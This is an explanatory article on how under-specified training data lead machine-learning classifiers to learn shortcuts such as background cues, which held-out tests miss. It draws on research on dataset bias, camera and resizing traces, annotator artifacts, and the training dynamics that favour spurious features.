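# Dataset-reality mismatch: how under-specified training data leads models to shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

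## What does it mean for training data to under-specify a task?

Dataset-reality mismatch is a difference between the patterns in a machine-learning dataset and the patterns in the situations where people later use the trained model. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and any dataset covers only a small and uneven part of the cases the model will encounter. Training data under-specify a task when several rules fit the data equally well but give different answers on cases the data lack. Training still produces one of these rules, and often it is an easy one, called a shortcut, that works inside the dataset but fails elsewhere.

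*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered failures from image recognition, language processing, medical imaging and game playing, and argued that they were symptoms of one underlying problem. Earlier writers had discussed this problem as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner's posture. The terms still vary, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a research field fractured by its terminology.

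### Building and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories: this photograph shows a cow, that one a camel. Nobody writes the rule by hand. Developers collect examples, attach the right answer to each (its label), and pick a type of program, nowadays usually a neural network, whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training begins with arbitrary values for those numbers. It compares the program's answers with the labels, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times over. In its plainest form the quantity that training lowers is an average,

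(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to the i-th input, yᵢ is the label of that input, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as answer and label part ways. The formula has no term for why a label is right. A rule that reaches "cow" by way of the animal and a rule that reaches it by way of the scenery earn the same penalty.

Low error on the training examples proves little by itself, because a program could store the answers and look them up. Developers therefore shuffle the examples before training and set some aside, often a fifth, as in the worked example of a Princeton textbook chapter on statistical learning. They use this held-out test set only for scoring. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

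Held-out testing assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls this a strong assumption but says that without something like it there would be no reason to trust a model on new data. The Princeton chapter says that a model's predictions hold only for data from the distribution it was fitted to. Shuffling the data before splitting it ensures that the held-out part meets the assumption, but nothing ensures that the photographs a user takes next year will.

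### A thousand cows and camels

Suppose the collection holds 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. The example is adapted from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in deserts. Changing "most" to "all" keeps the arithmetic simple.

Developers have 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. They shuffle them, train a model on 800 and hold out 200 for testing. They want the model to judge by the animal, but a model that takes the shortcut of judging by the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, also gets every photograph right in both training and testing. A different shuffle changes nothing, because the two rules agree on all 1,000 photographs. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that the cows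 stand on sand and the camels on grass, judging by the animal still scores 100%, but judging by the ground scores 0%. The original photographs are usually called aligned examples, because the shortcut gives the right answer on them, and the swapped ones are called conflicting examples, because it gives the wrong answer.

Would a larger collection help? If animal and ground are the only things that vary, there are four possible scenes, and a rule has to give one of two answers to each, which makes sixteen possible rules. The data fix the answers for two scenes. Four rules survive, all of them perfect in training and on the held-out part:

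| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Judge by the ground | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only for a cow on grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| "Camel" only for a camel on sand | cow | camel | cow | cow |

A million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would confirm the answers in the first two columns again but would not help settle the other two. Probability theory gives the same result. Someone who starts out thinking the animal rule and the ground rule are equally likely sees a cow on grass with the label "cow". Both rules predict that label with certainty, so the observation multiplies the odds between them by one, and the odds stay even however many such photographs follow.

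*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes under-specification for data of any kind by considering the set of all rules whose average error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two of these rules must agree on nearly every example from the source, because each agrees with nearly every label. So neither the training examples nor a held-out sample from the same source gives a reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

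Examples in which the animal and background conflict can distinguish between the rules, which even a million photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand could not do. Lee and colleagues point out that the label of a single cow in the desert is enough to distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier. Narrowing the full table to one rule takes two pictures, because a cow on sand labeled "cow" is still consistent with the fourth rule, and a camel on grass labeled "camel" is needed to rule it out.

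The extra information can come from a person instead of a photograph. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a person could inspect which region of the image drives each rule's answers and reject the rule that depends on the background. But that person already knows that the animal is what counts, which the labels do not specify. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly argues that separating the features that are causally related to a label from those that merely accompany it requires additional information.

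Some collections contain a hint of this kind but lose it when the data are prepared. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in the first and 90% in the second. The difference suggests that pasture depends more on where the photograph was taken than on what a cow is. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the UK, where cows are mostly on grass, and Goa in India, where a larger share of them are on beaches. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes the hint. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this happened to MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test parts would resemble each other. The thousand photographs would contain no such hint even before shuffling if every cow in both countries stood on grass, because the grass would be as stable a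 guide as the animal.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows in different settings. For a cow on a pasture, its top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, "cow" was not among the top five labels, which included "water", "seashore" and, in one case, "mammal".

Beery and colleagues followed that anecdote with a controlled measurement. They took pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on 15 kinds of animal at ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten sites and on pictures from nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. The scenery does not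 explain all of it either. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, a slightly larger ratio than before. Lighting and camera angle also vary between sites, and cropping does not remove those differences.

### Shortcuts, shifts and the word "spurious"

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on an i.i.d. test set but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training source. The intended rule works on all three. Most possible rules fail even on the training data, and some fit the training data but fail on the i.i.d. test set.

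Their demonstration uses small images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could classify these images by at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the companion article for general readers, describes location and shape as equally valid solutions under the training setup.

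The definition depends on a human purpose, because someone has to decide which out-of-distribution tests are fair. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. A customer who wanted to sort landscapes could relabel the same thousand photographs "grass" and "sand", and would then object to a model that relied on the animal.

Distribution shift is a change between training and use in how often inputs and labels occur or how they relate to each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts it into three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the categories change but each category looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes.

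Swapping the backgrounds is a covariate shift, because a cow on sand is still a cow. To someone who could see only the ground, it would look like a concept shift, because grass would now mean "camel". A shift exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link the shortcut depends on. If users photograph nine cows on grass for every camel on sand, the label proportions have changed a lot, but a rule based on the ground still scores 100%.

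That link is roughly what people mean by a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalise to unseen data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. A paper could count in more than one category. Only 4% appealed to causation, although in statistics a spurious correlation is one that arises by chance or through a third factor. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still generalise. Bell and Wang mention the link between tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon, though neither causes the other. The link is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight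 might do reasonably well.

Formal definitions of spurious correlation also disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated whenever knowing it changes the probability of some label in the training data. Taken literally, that includes the camel's hump as well as the sand. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) reports an argument for a deliberately broad definition, in which every simple correlation between one feature and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious because real competence depends on how the features combine. Arjovsky and colleagues give the most useful definition for studying shortcuts. They call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past, which includes the sand but not the hump.

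### When the shortcut ties, and when it wins

So far the shortcut and the intended rule have scored equally, but this isn't always the case. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training setting and the setting of use. When there is such a mismatch, the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule does, whereas in underspecification the two fit equally well.

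The two rules no longer tie if 100 of the thousand photographs show the animal as a speck too distant to identify. Judging by the animal is then no better than guessing on those 100, so it gets about half of them right and scores 95% overall. Judging by the ground still scores 100%, and so does a mixed rule that uses the animal where it is identifiable and the ground where it is not. Lowering the training error below 5% now means using the ground. After the swap, the animal rule still scores 95%, but the mixed rule drops to 90% and the ground rule to zero. Surgical ink can have the same effect in photographs of moles. If clinicians mark the moles that worry them, the ink provides information about their judgement beyond what the skin alone would show.

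Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. A quantity X₁ influences an outcome Y, with random noise of variance 10, and Y influences X₂, with noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. Predicting from X₁ alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best combination puts a weight of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂, and cuts the error to about 0.9. Any method that minimises training error will therefore rely heavily on X₂. If something later fixes X₂ at a million regardless of Y, the combined prediction will be off by roughly 900,000, while a prediction from X₁ alone will be as accurate as before.

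*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes conflict in its definition of a shortcut. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that, during training, the spurious part carry information about the answer that the core part lacks, and that it carry no such information in use. The ink and X₂ meet this definition, but the original thousand photographs do not, because the ground adds nothing once the animal is known. Such a definition excludes the tie, even though the ground rule learned from a tie fails just as badly on a beach.

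D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The training data are only one part of the pipeline, and the same images can leave more possible solutions in one pipeline than in another. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. When the pipeline does not enforce a requirement, whether the model meets it can depend on arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training.

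Under a structural conflict, a developer who insists on the intended rule has to accept and defend lower accuracy on the held-out test, five points lower in the case of the distant specks. Under underspecification, a model that relies on the animal is already among the best-scoring models the pipeline could return, but the developer can't identify it from its score.

### Three other faults

Overfitting, or fitting the noise in the training examples, lowers the score on the held-out set, so an ordinary test detects it, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes that test. Leakage means that test questions get into the training data, like an exam that students see in advance (a comparison from a set of UBC course slides). A model using a shortcut can get a perfect score even when no questions have leaked. Wrong labels teach the model false answers, but all thousand labels in the cow and camel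 collection are correct.

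## Why do datasets capture so little of the variety of the world?

The thousand cows and camels varied in two respects and covered two of the four possible scenes. Real photographs vary in many more respects, including the animal, its pose and distance, the background, the light, the weather, the season, the viewing angle, the camera, and whatever stands in the way. If there were ten independent factors with ten values each, they could combine in ten billion (10¹⁰) ways. A million photographs would cover at most one combination in ten thousand. A billion would cover at most a tenth of the combinations, and an eleventh factor with ten values would cut that to a hundredth.

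A model doesn't need to see every combination of the ten factors. Any two of them have only 100 joint values, so if someone drew the million photographs evenly from all the combinations, each pairing, such as a cow with sand, would appear about 10,000 times. Identifying the animal by the ground would then be no better than guessing, even in training. But people collect the photographs that are easy to get. In those photographs the factors are correlated, so some pairings stay rare however large the dataset grows.

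### How collecting ties factors together

The first limit on a dataset's variety is its source. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes a collection of about 99 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found that the collection leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people doing things together, which they attributed to what Flickr users like to post. Two collections gathered from web pages, Conceptual 12M and DataComp, contain more logos, product shots and other digital graphics.

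Collecting images by search term narrows the variety further. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, noted that a Google image search for "mug" returned mugs with nearly all the handles facing right. Pictures found by keyword also tend to have the object in the middle. Querying several search engines in several countries helps somewhat, but still returns only pictures that somebody chose to publish under that word.

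The places shown in an image dataset depend on who took the pictures. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) cites an analysis of the Flickr collection that found a skew towards the United States and towards a minority of users who upload far more than the rest. A dataset with this skew will have few pictures of cows on beaches in Goa, and someone training a cow detector on it has no particular reason to notice.

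Filtering then removes some of what was collected. One widely used subset of the Flickr collection holds 15 million pictures. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), it keeps only items with a title in natural language, a description in English, or both, because much of the original text was file names and camera settings. The English criterion presumably favours the same countries again. The makers of DataComp kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, an older labelled collection in which one object usually fills the frame. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is why DataComp has the fewest different objects per picture of the three collections. The makers also kept images that an existing model, CLIP, scored as matching their captions well, which favours pictures with writing in them.

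The list of allowed labels matters too, because it determines what counts as a difference. Annotators may label the same thing "lawn" or "grass". Torralba and Efros remark that if a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will call the side view of a family saloon a car. Labels also define what is *not* a car, but people rarely think about those examples. Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on six datasets separately, then tested each on its own cars mixed with non-cars from all six. For three of the datasets, average precision (a score for how well a detector ranks true cars above everything else) fell by 16 to 20%. It did not fall for ImageNet, whose non-cars were more varied. They also note that because nearly every boat is on water, a classifier has to see many rivers and lakes without boats before water stops being a useful cue for boats.

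### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, no one could do better than chance at guessing which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with an experiment called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple linear classifier to name the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 recognition datasets. It was right on 39% of new images, where chance would be 8%, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

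Some differences between datasets are harmless, because the makers had different aims, with some wanting city streets and others countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated their test of whether a classifier could name an image's source dataset, using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier correctly named the source of 61% of the crops, against 20% by chance. The cars from Caltech-101 were mostly in side view, those from ImageNet were often racing cars, and those in LabelMe often had small objects in front of them.

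They also measured how much worse classifiers do on other datasets. Car classifiers had an average precision of 53.4% on their own dataset's test images and 27.5% on those of the other five datasets. Training on Caltech-101 gave 96.9% on its own test images and 26.7% on the others, while training on PASCAL VOC gave 35.2% and 32.6%. Caltech-101 therefore produced the worse general car classifier, despite its much higher score on its own images. Test sets also differ in difficulty, so these drops don't measure the effect of the training data alone. A classifier trained on ImageNet to recognize people did better on the other datasets than on its own, helped by two very easy test sets.

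Torralba and Efros also measured the loss in training examples. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. Modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would have taken about 50,000 examples from LabelMe.

Those datasets were small, and most had a narrow purpose. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with web collections that were meant to be broad. A modern network trained on a million images each from the Flickr collection, CC and DataComp correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, it scored 69.2%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 62% for each of the 20 possible combinations of three collections from the six.

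To test whether the network was just memorising, Liu and He split the Flickr collection at random into three pretend datasets. With few enough images, a network could memorise the training answers, but it scored at chance on new images, as expected when the datasets don't differ. People found the real datasets hard to tell apart. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, very few by modern standards, reached 72.4%.

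### What the accuracy measures

It is suspicious that a tiny network beat people so easily, because people should be able to see differences in what the collections show. Liu and He tested whether the network relied on traces of file compression or colour processing. They blurred the images, added noise and shifted the colours, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

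In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that earlier researchers had overlooked one such trace, the original size of the image. These networks take images of a fixed size, so developers resize every image to, say, 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing leaves faint patterns that depend on the original dimensions, and the typical dimensions differ between datasets. To test this, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the dataset game. The networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640, a size common in CC, the networks each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank every real photograph to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which blurs the patterns without fully removing them. Accuracy fell from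 about 85% to about 70%.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They shrank each picture, enlarged it again, subtracted the result from the original, and trained networks on the difference alone. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. But shrinking and enlarging a picture blurs it, so the difference contains the scene's fine detail, including outlines, as well as traces of resizing.

As an alternative, they propose semantic clustering, which never shows a network the dataset names. It uses DINOv2, an existing network trained without labels to give different crops and recolourings of an image the same list of numbers. After an algorithm sorts the images into three groups by the similarity of these lists, the researchers match the groups to the datasets in whichever way fits best. The match was correct for 47% of images with three datasets and 31% with five, where chance is 20%. The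 same procedure recovered the ten categories of a standard object dataset with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

The three collections probably do not show nearly the same things, even though the clusters match the datasets only weakly. Clustering finds the largest divisions among the pictures, and these may have little to do with which dataset each picture came from. It would miss a real difference in content that cuts across those divisions. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of groups from two to ten, and the match with the datasets stayed weak, but ten groups are few for the contents of the web.

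Experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest something in between. They removed one kind of information after another from the same three collections and retrained a classifier each time. Chance accuracy is 33.3% throughout.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A one-paragraph description, as text | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description, as text | 63.8% |
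| A new picture generated from the one-sentence description | 58.1% |
| The photograph's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The photograph's average colour | 48.5% |

The row for generated pictures is the most useful. A single image generator made all of them, so they don't preserve the original file's size or compression, yet a classifier still identified the source of 58% of them. The text descriptions came from a model that looked at the original images, and a blurry file might sometimes have affected its wording, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. So the collections do differ in content, more than clustering suggests but much less than the 84.7% figure suggests.

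A score above chance is weak evidence that a difference matters. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, ran the same test on text written by language models. They trained three models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training text. A classifier still identified which model had written a passage 46% of the time, against 33% by chance.

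Liu and He also repeated Torralba and Efros's tests across datasets, which reveal more about how dataset differences affect models. Their six collections share no labels, so they compared networks on a training task that needs none. On each collection, the network trained on that collection did best. Training on a mixture of all six, with no more images in total, gave the best average. Original image size may also contribute to this result, but whatever the cause, training on one broad web collection did not fully substitute for training on another.

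### The camera in the picture

Resizing traces can become shortcuts only if they correlate with the labels. They do by construction in the dataset game, and they might in ordinary training data because people photograph different subjects with different equipment and process the files differently.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, retain traces of how a photograph was taken and processed. How similar these numbers are for two photographs depends partly on compression and camera model, as well as on what the photographs show. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using some 40 million web images that still carried camera data and sorting their captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football had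 longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and birds and kitchens in exposure time. An encoder trained to match images with captions can therefore do slightly better by using traces of the camera settings.

To show that such links cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues created one. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each ImageNet category, and recompressed a chosen share of the images with their category's setting and the rest with random settings. As that share grew, the trained network's internal numbers revealed more about the compression setting, and also about resizing, aperture and camera make, which nobody had manipulated. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training set, so a held-out test drawn from the altered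 dataset would have shown an improvement.

Natural links are much weaker than the planted ones. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link), the link between compression and category was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and planted links this weak did not noticeably harm accuracy. Camera settings may matter more. The researchers trained separate encoders on three sets of web images of equal size, one with a weaker link than usual between topic and camera settings, one with a typical link, and one with a stronger link. The encoders then had to find a photograph of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. The stronger the link in training, the more the result depended on which cameras had taken the wrong candidates.

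A classifier can use traces of the equipment that took an image to predict its label, even when the object isn't visible. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition benchmarks in which researchers cut a small, apparently blank piece of background out of every image and trained a classifier on the pieces alone. The classifier identified the missing object more often than chance on every benchmark. The effect was largest for collections photographed under controlled conditions, perhaps because all the pictures of one object were taken in one session with the same lighting. Medical images have the same problem because each hospital has its own scanners.

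### When people write the examples

Photographs usually exist before anyone labels them, but in many text datasets paid workers write the examples to order, and their habits become part of the data. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically how this can make single words correlate with labels.

They start from the idea that understanding a sentence means combining its parts, so no single word should reveal the label in a fair test of understanding. "Amazing", for example, can appear in praise, in sarcasm, or after "not". They define a competency problem as a task in which each label is equally likely given any one feature. If the task has two labels, each has a probability of one half whichever word is present.

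Now suppose a worker has to write positive and negative reviews. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" comes to mind, the worker rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Out of 100 imagined reviews with the word, the 50 positive ones all survive, and so do 50(1 − r) of the negative ones. Among the surviving reviews that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is

1/(2 − r).

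If the worker never rejects such reviews, the share is one half. It rises to two-thirds if the worker rejects half of them, and to one if the worker rejects them all, so that the word predicts the label perfectly. Gardner and colleagues offer rejection as a rough model of the outcome, not as a description of how people compose sentences.

Collecting more reviews from the same workers doesn't change the share, but it makes the difference from one half easier to detect. With r at 0.1, the share is 52.6%. That difference is hard to distinguish from chance among 100 occurrences of the word, but among about 1,400 it reaches two standard errors. Large datasets therefore show many more suspicious words than small ones, even if the workers' habits are no worse. Hiring more workers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they have all read the same instructions or use the same phrases.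 When Gardner and colleagues tested a well-known set of sentence pairs, they flagged obvious giveaways such as "nobody", but also ordinary words such as "for" and "near".

They conclude that in language understanding every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious, which is the broad definition mentioned earlier. Jacob Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different correlations. For example, a collection of reviews by people who like pizza might include "the pizza was amazing", with both "pizza" and "amazing" correlated with positive labels. We can easily imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, but not ones who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

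Eisenstein built a small artificial grammar to show where correlations between words and labels come from. In it, "pizza" predicts praise whenever good reviews are more often about pizza than about sushi. This can happen even when annotators are careful. A dataset builder can remove the link by balancing the two foods, but "delicious" will still predict praise unless negation is balanced as well. For no word to predict the label, sentences like "the pizza wasn't delicious" would have to be as common as plain ones in both good and bad reviews. Real language isn't balanced this way, and a larger grammar would add further conditions. So nearly every word in nearly every dataset will correlate with the label, and the correlations alone do not show which words are dangerous. Identifying those words requires knowing that the food is irrelevant to the verdict and the adjective is relevant. *Are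 All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction between words that are irrelevant to the label and words that affect it but do not determine it on their own.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gardner and colleagues grant that someone who only wants to sort film reviews should use the word "amazing", and that the word misleads only when it is taken as evidence of understanding. Their model still explains how a writer's habit becomes a pattern in the data. But one of their own results favours Eisenstein. They tested whether the verb and preposition alone predict which word the last phrase attaches to in sentences such as "we ate spaghetti with forks". The pair "have" and "of" predicted this almost perfectly. Gardner and colleagues note that this is no artifact, because a phrase with "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" outside archaic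 English.

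## Why does training favour the shortcut over the intended rule?

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a model can still learn the intended rule. When both rules fit the data equally well, as they did for the thousand cows and camels, which one the model learns depends on how training searches for a rule. Training can favour the shortcut because the model picks it up sooner, or because the shortcut fits the data with smaller weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

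Neural networks tend to learn simple predictive patterns before complex ones, or instead of them, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The term explains little unless "simple" is defined, and definitions vary between theories, from the numerical size of a feature to the number of bits needed to describe a rule.

### The first step of training

The effect of speed is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature always equals y. The shortcut feature z equals y in a share a of the examples (the aligned ones) and −y in the rest (the conflicting ones). The two features reach the model at different scales, √b_c for the intended feature and √b_s for the shortcut, and b_c and b_s are their strengths. In a photograph, strength might reflect how many pixels something covers. The model computes a score

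f = w_c · √b_c · y + w_s · √b_s · z

and answers +1 if the score is positive. Training lowers the average of the log loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which is the standard penalty for classifiers.

Suppose both weights start at zero. Every example then has a score of zero, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the corresponding input. For the intended feature this average is √b_c. For the shortcut it is √b_s(2a − 1), because the conflicting examples pull the other way and cancel some of the aligned ones. With a step size of η, the new weights are

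w_c = (η/2)√b_c and w_s = (η/2)√b_s(2a − 1).

Multiplying each weight by its input shows what it adds to the score. The intended feature adds (η/2)b_c in the direction of y, and the shortcut adds (η/2)b_s(2a − 1) in the direction of z. So the shortcut dominates after the first step if

b_s(2a − 1) > b_c.

The model then gets every conflicting example wrong, although the intended feature would have classified all of them correctly. A shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time needs only 1.25 times the strength of the intended feature to cause this, which means a scale about 12% larger. A shortcut that agrees 60% of the time needs five times the strength.

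Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived the same condition for very wide neural networks. They assumed that the network's weights stay close to their random starting values and that separate sets of weights process the two features. When they let the features' strengths vary between examples, the condition varied too, so a network may learn some conflicting examples early while its loss on others rises.

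They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Every few passes through the data, they scored the land birds on land backgrounds from the whole picture, from the bird alone and from the background alone. The scores from the background settled much faster than those from the bird.

The derivation covers only an initial period of training, and the model could correct itself later, so the shortcut's head start does not determine what the model finally learns. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias is therefore not a full explanation, because it describes early training but does not explain why a model fails to learn the more predictive feature afterwards. Their own explanation is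 based on margins.

### Small weights and large margins

The margin of an example is y·f, its label multiplied by the model's score. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger margin means a lower loss. The log loss never reaches zero, so once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, but their direction converges. Puli and colleagues rely on earlier mathematical work showing that, for linear models, the weights converge to the direction of the max-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

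Suppose the input is the pair (10z, y), so that the shortcut is ten times as large as the intended feature, and z equals y in every training example. The margin condition is then the same for all examples:

10w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest weights that satisfy it point in the same direction as (10, 1), because any part at right angles to that direction would add length without adding to the score. The solution is

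w = (10/101, 1/101).

The shortcut supplies 100/101 of the score, or about 99%, and the intended feature supplies the rest. These weights and w = (0, 1), which uses only the intended feature, both fit the training data perfectly, but these have a norm of about 0.1 and w = (0, 1) has a norm of 1. If the shortcut z flips sign, the margin becomes −100/101 + 1/101 = −99/101, and the answer is wrong.

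One conflicting example is enough to repair this. It adds the condition

−10w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₂ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is now (0, 1), which ignores the shortcut. This holds whether the conflicting example is one in ten or one in a million, because every example has to satisfy the margin condition.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found it puzzling that classifiers trained on real images rely on backgrounds even when the training data include some conflicting examples. In their simplest dataset, which had four kinds of points corresponding to cows and camels on grass and sand, the max-margin solution ignored the background unless it was perfectly correlated with the animal.

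### Memorising the exceptions

Real inputs contain many details that are unrelated to the label but distinguish one example from another. Suppose the input has 300 numbers: the shortcut 10z, the intended feature y, and 298 noise features drawn from a standard normal distribution for each example. Only one of the 1,000 training examples is conflicting.

A model can now use the shortcut for the other 999 examples and memorise the exception by giving the noise features weights proportional to the exception's noise. The dot product of the exception's noise with itself is about 298, while its dot product with another example's noise is typically about 17, positive or negative. These weights therefore change the exception's score a lot and the other scores only slightly.

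If the shortcut contributes about 1.5 to the score and the memorised pattern about 2.5, all 1,000 examples have a margin of at least 1. The squares of these weights add up to about 0.04, compared with 1 for the intended feature alone. The max-margin solution can't have a larger sum, so its weight on the intended feature can't exceed about 0.2, and most of the score has to come from the shortcut. The memorised pattern doesn't fit the noise in a new conflicting example, so the model will almost always get that example wrong. Each further exception in the training data needs its own memorised pattern, which increases the sum, so the advantage over using the intended feature shrinks as exceptions become more common.

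Puli and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with more exceptions. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions and a shortcut ten times as large as the intended feature. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, the model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't. The training loss was around a billionth, so training had not stalled. The model had fitted the training examples that conflicted with the shortcut by using the noise in them.

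Puli and colleagues also proved a general theorem about when the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. This almost certainly happens if fewer than a tenth of the training examples conflict with the shortcut, the input has enough dimensions for the number of conflicting examples, and the shortcut is large enough. The solution then does no better than chance on new conflicting examples. They showed that the result also holds when a model has fewer adjustable numbers than training examples, as in their experiment. Many researchers had blamed shortcuts on the opposite case, called overparameterisation.

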